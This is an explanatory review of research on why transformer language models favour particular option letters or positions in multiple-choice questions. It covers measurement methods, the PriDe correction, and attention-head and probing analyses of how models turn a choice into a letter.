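# How transformers come to favour certain option letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

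## How a transformer answers a multiple-choice question

Selection bias is any tendency of a language model to choose an option in a multiple-choice question because of the option's label or its place in the list. Researchers have measured it in many models, and some have looked for the parts of the network that produce it. Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current systems. A transformer repeats a few kinds of part many times, so following one question through it is enough to see which parts could produce a bias.

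Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a small example. They asked Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model that can run on a phone, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat at A, light at B, solar at C and electrical at D, and the model answered A, correctly. They then moved every option down one letter, with the last going to the top, and asked again, until each option had stood at each letter. Phi-3-mini answered A all four times, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. In the three orders where A was wrong, the model divided its probability among the four letters like this:

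| Option at A | Letter of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 1.00, so the other two options together get at most about 0.01. "Electrical" gets 0.56 when it is at A and almost nothing when it is at B or C. "Heat" is the only option that gets a substantial probability when it is not at A. So the model favours the right answer to some degree, but something else pushes it slightly more strongly towards A. The model generally handles such material well. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it scored 94.6% on ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions that includes this one.

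The share that "heat" carries from letter to letter is the content-driven part of the choice, which depends on what the options say and follows an option when it is moved or relabelled. The pull towards A is selection bias, which could be either label bias, a preference for a particular symbol wherever it stands, or position bias, a preference for a place in the list whatever its symbol. The radiator question does not distinguish them, because A was first in every order. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) points out that ordinary prompts always tie each letter to a position in this way. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last place. Label bias is also called "token bias" or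 "symbol bias", and Ok and colleagues use "selection bias" only for preferences among letters.

Phi-3-mini would get the radiator question right on a test that lists "heat" first and wrong on one that lists it anywhere else. Such effects may not cancel out over a whole benchmark. If the correct answer is at A more often than elsewhere, a model that favours A scores higher as a result, and Ok and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the options changed how models ranked against each other. The bias is harder to detect in questions about preferences. When a model picks one of four policies, there is no answer key to check against, and a reader may mistake a bias towards A for an opinion. The size of the problem varies considerably between models. In two of the three closed models that Ok and colleagues tested, reordering the options changed an answer about as often as repeating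 the identical prompt did. Research on the internal causes requires access to a model's weights, however, so it uses open models, many of them small or old.

### From the prompt to four scores

The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and finally the word "Answer:". Phi-3-mini first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,064. It then looks up a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers, for each token, and from then on it works only on these vectors. They pass through 32 layers, each with an attention stage of 32 heads followed by a feed-forward stage.

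No layer overwrites a vector; each one adds to it. Researchers call the running total at a token the residual stream, and Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, a study of multiple-choice bias in the older GPT-2 models, write the update at layer ℓ as

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. The attention term is itself a sum with one entry per head, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) sets out for the same kind of question. In Phi-3-mini, then, the vector at the end of the last layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward layers. This is why tracing a bias to particular parts is feasible at all.

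Attention heads move information between tokens. A head makes two separable choices, one about where to look and one about what to copy. For the first, it computes a "query" vector at the current token and a "key" vector at each token it may look at, and it turns the match between them into weights that sum to one:

$$\text{weight}_{j} = \text{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_{j}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

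Here $j$ runs over those tokens and $d$ is the length of the query. For the second choice, the head computes a "value" from each token, averages the values using the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. On the radiator question, a head at the last token might attend mostly to the letter beside "heat" and copy that letter's identity forward. A biased head could attend to the first label whatever the options say, or attend to the right place but copy something that favours "A" anyway. Papers name a head by layer and number, so "18.31" is head 31 in layer 18.

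Transformers receive token order through positional encoding. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which acts on queries and keys. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The vector at the word "heat" can therefore contain information about the label "A" before it, but not the other way around. Linking an option's text to its label, so that choosing the text yields the right letter, is called symbol binding, and a transformer has to do it at the text's tokens or later. The last token comes after the question and all the options, so an attention head there can attend to any of them. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position, so nearly every study reads the answer there.

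Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, look at one token at a time and move nothing between tokens. Li and Gao describe them, following earlier work, as a kind of memory. Training fixes a large set of value vectors in each layer. For a given input the layer computes one coefficient per value vector and adds up the products:

$$m^{\ell} = \sum_{n} k^{\ell,n} v^{\ell,n}$$

The value vectors $v$ stay fixed while their coefficients $k$ change with the prompt. If a value vector points in the direction that raises the score of "A", any prompt that gives it a large coefficient pushes the answer towards A. A layout with "Answer:" at the end could be enough to produce that large coefficient, regardless of what the options contain.

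After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces logits, the scores of all 32,064 possible next tokens. Ok and colleagues keep only the logits of the four letters and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to the exponential of the difference between their logits. The probabilities in the table therefore give the differences between logits. A probability of 0.56 for A against 0.44 for the letter of "heat" means that A's logit was higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With "light" at A, the difference was about 0.75.

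These leads are also sums. Apart from the rescaling, every head and feed-forward layer adds its own positive or negative amount. Suppose one head or layer adds 0.3 to A relative to the other letters in every order. If it were removed and nothing later in the network changed in response, "heat" would win two of the three lost orders and still lose the third.

### Tools for finding the parts

The logit lens shows which tokens a vector inside the model promotes. It takes the vector from a middle layer, or the output of a single head or value vector, and multiplies it by the final matrix, which the model normally applies only after its last layer. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, did this for the option letters at every layer of four open models, using 100 questions from each of four test sets. Accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of random guessing, through most of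 the layers and then jumped. In Qwen3-4B on everyday-knowledge questions, it rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and hardly changed afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and gained another 17 points by the last layer.

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the model essentially selects its answer at that layer. The lens evidence is too weak to establish this because the lens detects only letters. A model that had selected the text "heat" ten layers earlier and converted it into a letter at layer 25 would produce the same curve. More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that middle layers may store information in a form that the final matrix cannot read properly, and that a token the lens can recover may play no part in what the model does next. A high lens score for "A" at some head shows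 that the head's output points towards "A", but not that the answer would change without that output.

Activation patching tests how a model's internal values affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values. They then run it on a second, similar prompt, replace one of the values with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. For example, the two prompts could ask the same question with the correct option at A in the first and at B in the second, using a question the model answers correctly both times. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer from B to A, that head carries information about the correct option's position.

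The direction of copying determines what is being tested. Suppose one prompt produces a behaviour and another does not. Copying a part's value from the first run into the second tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying it from the second into the first tests whether the part is necessary. The two tests often give different results. If two heads do the same job, either one can restore the behaviour and neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this result mathematically for an idealised model. If two heads must work together, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

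Patching can also miss sources of bias, because it detects only parts of the model whose values differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Patching between these prompts finds parts that distinguish the two leaders but misses any part that only represents that the answer is a country. By the same reasoning, a feed-forward layer that adds the same amount to "A" whatever the order of the options has the same value in both runs, so copying it across changes nothing.

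Path patching tests a single route through the model. In ordinary patching, an overwritten value affects everything downstream of it. In path patching, the researcher lets the new value reach only one chosen part and keeps the old value everywhere else. This can separate a head that raises the score of "A" directly from one that does so by changing where a later head attends, which ordinary patching may not do. Path patching takes more computation because there are far more possible routes than parts. Both kinds of patching give results only for the prompts in the experiment, and the same parts may not have the same roles under a different layout.

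Ablation removes a part's contribution without copying anything from a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over many prompts. If the lean towards A disappears, the lean depended on that part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no special meaning inside a model. Zeroing a part may therefore put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers prefer mean ablation. But mean ablation can miss a constant bias. If a part adds the same amount to "A" on every prompt, its average over multiple-choice prompts is that same amount, so mean ablation leaves the bias unchanged, while zero ablation removes it.

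A part can also matter more than its ablation suggests. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablated part appeared to have less than a third of its real effect. Finding a part also does not show where to repair the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes an experiment on stored facts in which the layers identified by tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit.

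To measure change in all these tests, Heimersheim and Nanda favour the difference between two logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near the point where the model's answer switches: adding 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy doesn't register any change too small to alter the top answer. However, the logit difference can make damage to the model look like the removal of a bias. Damage tends to push all four letters towards equal scores, which shrinks A's lead just as removing the bias would. On the radiator question, a real repair would have to give "heat" the highest probability whether it was listed at A, B, C or D.

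## Separating a preference for a letter from a preference for a place

Ordinary prompts always put A first, so a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first position lead to the same answers, although their causes would probably lie in different parts of the network. An attention head that attends mostly to the first option would favour that option even if its label were "Q". Someone who studied only ordinary prompts could see that this head's output raises the score of "A" and wrongly report a preference for the letter.

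A simplified formula makes the problem more precise. Suppose the score of an option is a sum

$$s = c_{\text{option}} + b_{\text{label}} + p_{\text{place}}$$

where $c$ depends on what the option says, $b$ on its label and $p$ on its place in the list. On ordinary prompts $b_{A}$ and $p_{1}$ always occur together, so a researcher can measure their sum but not either one alone, however many questions they use. To get at the two terms separately, they have to break the link between labels and places, or remove one of the two.

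### Rotating the options

Rotating the options under fixed letters, as in the radiator example, separates content from the combined letter and position bias, and most measurements start with it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured this bias in 20 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and members of the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. The test sets were MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues put every correct answer at the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% with all the answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. An instruction-tuned Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best at C.

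Zheng and colleagues measure bias by calculating a recall for each letter, which is the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. They don't use how often the model picks each letter, because that also depends on how often each letter is correct. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls in percentage points, so zero means that the model does equally well wherever the answer is. On MMLU, RStd was 8.5 for LLaMA-30B, 23.0 for Llama-2-7B and 4.1 for Llama-2-70B. RStd is a somewhat rough way to compare models, because a model that gets nearly everything right has a high recall at every letter and so a low RStd, even if it picks A whenever it doesn't know the answer. On ordinary prompts, RStd also doesn't separate label bias from position bias.

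The same work introduced a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at that letter})$$

To estimate the prior, PriDe takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and runs the model on each one with the options in every rotation. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Each option appears under each letter exactly once, so content adds the same amount to every letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the prior. PriDe therefore needs no answer key. For each remaining question, it runs the model once and divides the observed probabilities by the average prior from the sample.

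Suppose Phi-3-mini's prior, estimated from the sample, were 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter (both numbers are invented). On the radiator question, with "electrical" at A and "heat" at B, the model gave A 0.56 and B 0.44. Dividing by the prior gives 0.56/0.40 = 1.4 for A and 0.44/0.20 = 2.2 for B. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes to "heat". With "light" at A and "heat" at D, dividing gives 0.68/0.40 = 1.7 and 0.32/0.20 = 1.6, so A stays narrowly ahead. A single prior for all questions corrects too little when A's lead on a particular question is larger than usual.

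With a 5% sample, PriDe reduced LLaMA-30B's RStd on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6 while adding about 15% more computation. It slightly increased the RStd of Llama-2-70B, which had little bias to begin with, from 4.1 to 5.7. A prior from one subject area also worked reasonably well on others, which suggests that the bias is a fairly stable property of each model. But Zheng and colleagues point out that their prior contains both label bias and position bias. It reflects $b + p$ in the formula above, so PriDe can correct a model's answers but doesn't show where in the network the bias arises.

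### Shuffling the labels against the places

The direct way to separate the two preferences is to label the options with letters in shuffled order, such as B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every place, so a preference for a place averages out when recall is calculated for each letter. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling hardly changed RStd, which went from 5.5 to 5.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC. If place had been the main cause, most of the difference between letters should have disappeared. However, the shuffled prompt is unusual and accuracy fell by three or four points, so the model may not have been answering in quite the same way as it does with ordinary lettering.

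Researchers can score the same shuffled prompts twice, once by letter and once by place. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, using survey questions, which have no right answer. They took 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and randomised both the order of the options and their letters. A question with the options "male" and "female" then has four versions, including one with "B. Male" above "A. Female". They collected 3,000 responses to each question from each model they tested, drawn from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA families. An unbiased model would give every letter the same average probability across the versions, and would do the same for every place. Most models departed significantly from this on most questions, for both letters and places. Letter bias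 was more common than position bias and was widespread at every model size, whereas position bias became less common in larger models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour "A" because it is also a word that often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured "I" over "A". Having seen many exams in which A was correct would not predict this result, because few exams offer A and I side by side. The result suggests that the bias in small models comes partly from whatever makes them expect common opening words after a prompt like "Answer:", and that the cause may have little to do with multiple-choice questions themselves.

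They also tried labels that are about equally frequent in English, beginning with R, S, N and L. Label bias became somewhat less common, as expected, but position bias became much stronger in models of every size. The simple formula does not obviously predict this, since changing the labels should affect $b$ but not $p$. Part of the effect may be arithmetic. When a small model puts nearly all its probability on "A", a moderate preference for the first place barely changes the probabilities, but it becomes visible once no label dominates. Models may also rely more on place when the labels give them no basis for choosing. Either way, a measurement of position bias applies only to the labels used.

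### Removing the labels, or their meaning

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found striking evidence of label bias by deleting the option letters, which lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA across their 20 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0. They attributed the remaining bias to position, and it followed no clear pattern. On MMLU, RStd fell from 17.4 to 2.6 in LLaMA-13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 in LLaMA-30B. In Llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the two preferences had partly cancelled out before. They concluded that label bias was the main cause of the models' bias and that position bias depended heavily on the model and the task.

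However, deleting the letters also changes how the model answers, because it can no longer answer with a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the option it chose. For the open models, the researchers picked the option whose text was the most likely continuation of the prompt, adjusted for length. That likelihood depends heavily on the option's wording, which is the same in every position, so the method could reduce the influence of position as well as that of the label. It also made the open models less accurate, with LLaMA-13B falling from 55.3% to 39.4% on CommonsenseQA. The large drops in RStd for these models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more convincing because its accuracy hardly changed and the shuffling test is consistent with it.

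Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU with the option labels removed, the options in random order, or both. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's picks were from an even spread over the places, with zero meaning an even spread. The divergence was 0.0191 with neither change, 0.0101 without labels, 0.0033 with a random order and 0.0018 with both. Much of the fall with a random order may come from evening out where the correct answers stand. If the letters still run from A to D, a random order leaves A in first place and cannot remove a preference for the letter or the place. The larger fall therefore may not mean that order matters more than labels.

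Accuracy in this experiment was 67.6% at first. Removing the labels or reordering the answers alone left it at 64.6% or higher, but doing both lowered it to 23.8%. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had relied on labels and order as shortcuts. A fault in matching the unlabelled, reordered answers to the answer key would also produce a score close to random guessing. This explanation seems at least as likely, because each change had so little effect alone.

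With opaque labels, the model still answers by naming a label, but the labels have no natural order. Lower-case letters or numbers would not work, because "1" is as firmly tied to the first place as "A" is, unless the numbers run backwards, as they do in some experiments with long lists. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) used two-character codes with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that can read images. The model had to pick the best of three or four images generated for a written request, and saw each set in three rotated orders. If it had no preference for a place, it would pick the first image in 27.8% of calls. With letters, it picked the first image in 48.8% of calls when it also had to rank all the images, and in 44.8% when it only had to name one. With codes, it picked the first image in 51.8% of calls.

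The letters clearly did not cause this preference, so the result is nearly the opposite of the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Content still had a strong effect. The model chose images from the generator with the highest human ratings 86.7% of the time when they were in first place, 61.4% in second, 41.0% in third and 27.4% in fourth. For the lowest-rated generator, the rate fell from 22.0% to zero. An even spread of picks does not guarantee a stable choice. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, close to the even rate, but its choice still changed with the order on 43.0% of requests.

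### Prompts without content

Another approach keeps the list of options but removes any reason to prefer one. Some tests of decision-making models do this by repeating the same option at every label. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used random words instead. Their test set, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions of five to twenty random words, each with four options that are also random words. One option is arbitrarily marked correct, so content cannot help a model score above 25%. They gave the questions to 13 open models after five worked examples of the same kind, and every model scored about 25% in the original random order.

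The researchers then put the correct answer in the same place in the test question and all five examples, trying each place in turn. In the usual format, where options are lettered and the model answers with a letter, some models now scored over 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. A fixed preference for a letter or a place can't explain these averages, because a model that always answered A would score 100% with the answers at A and zero with them at B, C or D, averaging 25%. Anything above that comes from the examples. If the answer to all five is C, the model answers C to the test question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it. Examples can also change a bias on real questions. In the 2023 tests, LLaMA-30B avoided C when given no examples but favoured it when given five.

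Nowak and colleagues also changed the labels and the form of the answer separately, which the label-removal test of 2023 had not done. When they replaced all four letters with the same dash but still asked for a letter, scores on NonsenseQA fell only partly. The examples still ended in a letter that a model could copy. When they kept the letters but asked for the full text of the option, six of the 13 models scored close to 25%. With both changes, eight models did. Changing the form of the answer had more effect than changing the labels. This result concerns copying from examples, so it applies only loosely to fixed preferences. Their experiment on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is a better guide to those. There they left the examples alone and moved only the test question's correct answer. Dashes and full-text answers made accuracy vary less between places in nine of the 13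 models, and more in the other four.

The null prompts in SCOPE contain no examples and no real question. Jeong and colleagues wrote prompts like "If you had to pick, which would it be?", followed by random letters as the options. They ran such prompts 1,000 times and counted how often the model picked each place. Because the letters are random, any preference for a particular letter averages out, and the counts mainly reflect the model's preference for certain places.

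SCOPE then uses these counts to decide where to put the correct answers in a real test. If the model picks place $i$ with probability $p_i$, the correct answer goes there with a probability proportional to $1/p_i$. Suppose a model picks the four places 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The correct answer then goes to them 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time, and a model that guessed by place alone would be right in

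$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} = \frac{4}{20.83} \approx 19\%$$

of cases, where $q_i$ is the probability of putting the answer at place $i$ and $n$ is the number of options. Jeong and colleagues prove that this figure never exceeds $1/n$, and they present that as a guarantee of fairness. But spreading the correct answers evenly over the places would give exactly 25% here, whatever the model's preference. SCOPE goes further and turns the preference against the model.

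Jeong and colleagues report a figure of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions. The figure cannot be lower than the smallest $p_i$, so Sonnet must have picked at least one place no more than about four times in 1,000 null prompts. This extreme preference seems to have made little difference on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, Sonnet was right in at least three of five attempts on 419 of 500 questions in the original order, and on 417 after SCOPE had moved the correct answers towards places Sonnet seldom picked. (SCOPE also moves the most similar wrong option away from the right one, which may have made up for some loss.) Claude 3 Haiku was more sensitive. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when Jeong and colleagues put the correct answers only at places where it showed little preference. Null prompts show what a model does when nothing else decides the matter, so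 the effect on its answers to real questions has to be measured separately.

### Choosing a test

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does the score depend on where the right answer stands? | Rotate the options under fixed letters |
| Does a letter attract choices wherever it stands? | Shuffle letters against places and score by letter |
| Does a place attract choices whatever its label? | Shuffle and score by place, or use codes with no natural order |
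| Does the bias depend on answering with a letter? | Change the labels and the form of the answer separately |
| What does the model pick when content gives no reason? | Null prompts without examples |
| Does the model copy the answers in its examples? | Random-word questions with every example answer at one place |

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from using different tests, but models also differ from one another. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family with the same training data, and they guess that the bias comes from an interaction between the data, the size of the model and details of training. The task may matter as well. On MMLU, the answers that PriDe changed were mostly ones in which the model had little confidence, which is consistent with bias deciding only the close cases. The results for the image judge fit this less well,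 since Seo found that Qwen3-VL-4B's choice depended on the order for 62.8% of requests in the group where human ratings of the images were closest and 53.6% in the group where they were furthest apart.

The 2023 finding that labels matter more than places is a reasonable summary of the text models of that time, but a poor basis for assumptions about another model. Before tracing a bias, a researcher should run the shuffling test on the same model with the same prompt format. If the test shows that the preference follows the letter, activation patching needs pairs of prompts that change an option's label but keep its place, and if the preference follows the place, the pairs should move the option but keep its label.

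## Tracing how the model turns its choice into a letter

An attention head can raise the score of "A" by attending to that label and copying it forward. This helps the model answer correctly when A is right, and is a bias only if it also happens on questions where A is wrong. To tell useful copying from bias, researchers need to know how a model produces the right letter.

Results from several groups fit together reasonably well. In the radiator question with "heat" at B, the model stores something like a score at the end of each option as it reads the list. Attention heads in the middle layers carry the outcome to the last token, apparently more as "the second option" than as "heat" or "B". Later heads use this to find the second label and copy its letter, and the last layers raise the logit of "B" until it is the highest in the vocabulary. However, the evidence for the different steps comes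 from different models, and some of it conflicts.

A model can know the answer to a question and still fail to give the right letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU with five worked examples. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the options instead. The 70-billion version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. Even when a question only asked which option matched a given word, the smaller versions did no better than chance. They still put their probability on the four letters, so they had learned the format but not which letter went with which text.

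In Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the ability to turn a choice into a letter appeared quite suddenly during training. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* tested the model on questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Before that point, content had almost no influence on the letter, so little would have counteracted any selection bias.

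### Judging the options

Because of the causal mask, an option's last token is the first that can reflect its whole text, and a line break comes straight after it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used linear probes on the vectors at these line breaks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the model would choose the option that had just ended. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, fitted to predict some property.

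The probes worked poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers onwards. Wong and colleagues fitted them on school science questions and then tested them on a much simpler task ("This object is white. What color is this object?"). On that task, the probes picked out the right option every time from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. The line breaks therefore seem to hold a fairly general score for how good an option is.

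A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also changed the score. They took pairs of prompts with different right letters and copied only the probe's score from one to the other:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (s_{\text{other}} - s)\,w$$

Here $r$ is the vector at the line break, $w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, $s$ is the score in this prompt and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the score in the other. Only the score part of the vector changes. One version gave a wrong option the right option's high score and gave the right option a low one. This moved the logit of the wrong option's letter 75% to 87% of the way to its value in the other prompt in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen. A second version gave each option the score of the same text in the other prompt, and the letter's logit hardly moved or moved slightly in the wrong direction.

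Wong and colleagues take this difference to mean that the score is tied more to an option's letter than to its content. A simpler explanation is that the same text was the correct answer in both prompts, so its score was already high and the second version of the experiment changed almost nothing. If so, the first version is fairly good evidence that the score influences the choice, but the second provides little evidence about whether the score is tied to letters.

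Some researchers call a direction like this a "correct answer feature". The model could use it to score each option as it reads it, and a later attention head could then attend to the option with the highest score. This cannot be the only mechanism, because the model sometimes lacks the information to judge an option when it reads it. For example, when asked which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot judge the first hand before it has read the second. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the causal mask prevents any of the options' vectors from reflecting the question.

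Some Llama 3 models still answer well when the question follows the options. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gets 91.8% of ARC-Easy questions right in this layout, compared with 98.6% in the usual one. Nearly the same attention heads have the largest direct effects on the correct letter in both layouts, and this also holds for two smaller Llama models on easier tasks. This suggests that these models answer in much the same way in both layouts, and so do not rely mainly on a correctness score in either.

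But direct effects only reveal heads that change the letter's logit directly, so the comparison would miss two different ways of choosing an option that feed into the same final heads. Most of the Llama models were also slightly less accurate with the question last, which is expected if the score helps when it is available. The comparison rules out the score as a complete explanation, but a model could still use it on ordinary prompts, and the copying experiment suggests that some do.

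### Gathering the result at the last token

The outcome then has to get from the options to the last token. To find the parts involved, Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much every head and feed-forward layer in the largest Chinchilla directly raised the right letter above the average of the four letters:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{R}\left(w_{\text{right}} \cdot f - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{x \in \{A,B,C,D\}} w_{x} \cdot f\right)$$

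In this formula, $f$ is the part's output, $w_x$ is the row of the final matrix for letter $x$, and $R$ is the factor by which the model rescales its final vector. In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 parts from one question into another with a different right letter, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

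Head 24.18 stood out because it had a small direct effect but a large total effect. Path patching showed that its output changes where later heads attend. From the last token, it attends to the end of the correct option's text and brings back information. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers and found two others, 19.51 and 26.20. These heads sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The analysis was preliminary and did not establish how the heads find the correct option.

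Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, studied this step in 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They scored each option $i$ by how well a head's query at the last token matches its key at the line break after the option:

$$S_i = q_{\text{last}} \cdot k_i$$

They called this the query-key score, and they computed it before rotary encoding adjusts the two vectors for distance. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. For each test set, they chose the head that did best on a 5% sample and compared it with the model's own output on the rest, without worked examples in the prompt:

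| Model | Test set | Model's own accuracy | Best head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HaluDialogue (answers in a dialogue) | 18.9% | 68.7% |

A single head usually did better than the whole model, sometimes by a wide margin. The largest gaps are hard to interpret because every question also had the options "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. Llama-3.1-70B scored 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options, so it may often have chosen one of the extra two. The researchers also used known answers from each test set to choose the head, which gave it an advantage over the model.

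Selection bias probably explains part of the gap. PriDe, which divides out a model's average preference for each letter, narrowed the gap, and so did worked examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag, Llama-3.1-8B's output was right both before and after the options were reshuffled for only 22.5% of questions, compared with 54.3% for the head. But Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the heads' scores also sometimes favoured certain options, and these preferences partly matched those in the model's output. So at least some of the bias is already present in the middle layers, before the model produces a letter.

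They call these heads select-and-copy heads because each one selects an option and copies information from it. Four of them (16.19, 17.26, 17.29 and 18.9) scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B's own output on all four real test sets. When the outputs of all heads that scored above chance were set to zero, the model's accuracy fell nearly to chance. The model evidently needs these heads, although zero ablation can also lower accuracy by giving later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

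Research on persuasion found similar heads. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used questions that a model answered correctly after a neutral sentence but wrongly after a passage arguing for a particular wrong option. They copied the output of one part of the model at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded one. In Llama-3 8B, copying the output of head 17.24 did the most to restore the right answer. They call it a decision head. Like the content gatherers, it attends mainly to the ends of the options and not to their labels.

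Copying only this head's attention weights raised the probability of the right option by 42 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the 47 points from copying its whole output. The head mostly passes on whatever it attends to, and the persuasive passage works largely by moving its attention. Sun and colleagues found that the attention score of option $j$ is close to a product of three numbers:

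$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_{\text{last}}) \times c \times (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_{\text{last}}$ and $r_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at the last token and at the end of option $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions, and $c$ is a fixed positive number. The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive on the prompts tested, so the option with the largest third factor gets the most attention. When the researchers raised the corresponding part of the head's key at any one of the four options, the model chose that option more often.

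The third factor is better understood as a measure of how strongly the model favours an option than as a correct-answer feature, because a persuasive passage can raise it for a wrong option. A preference for the first position could act on the same measure by raising it slightly at the first line break in every prompt. The decision head would then copy the first option too often, even though the head was working as usual and the cause of the bias lay in earlier layers.

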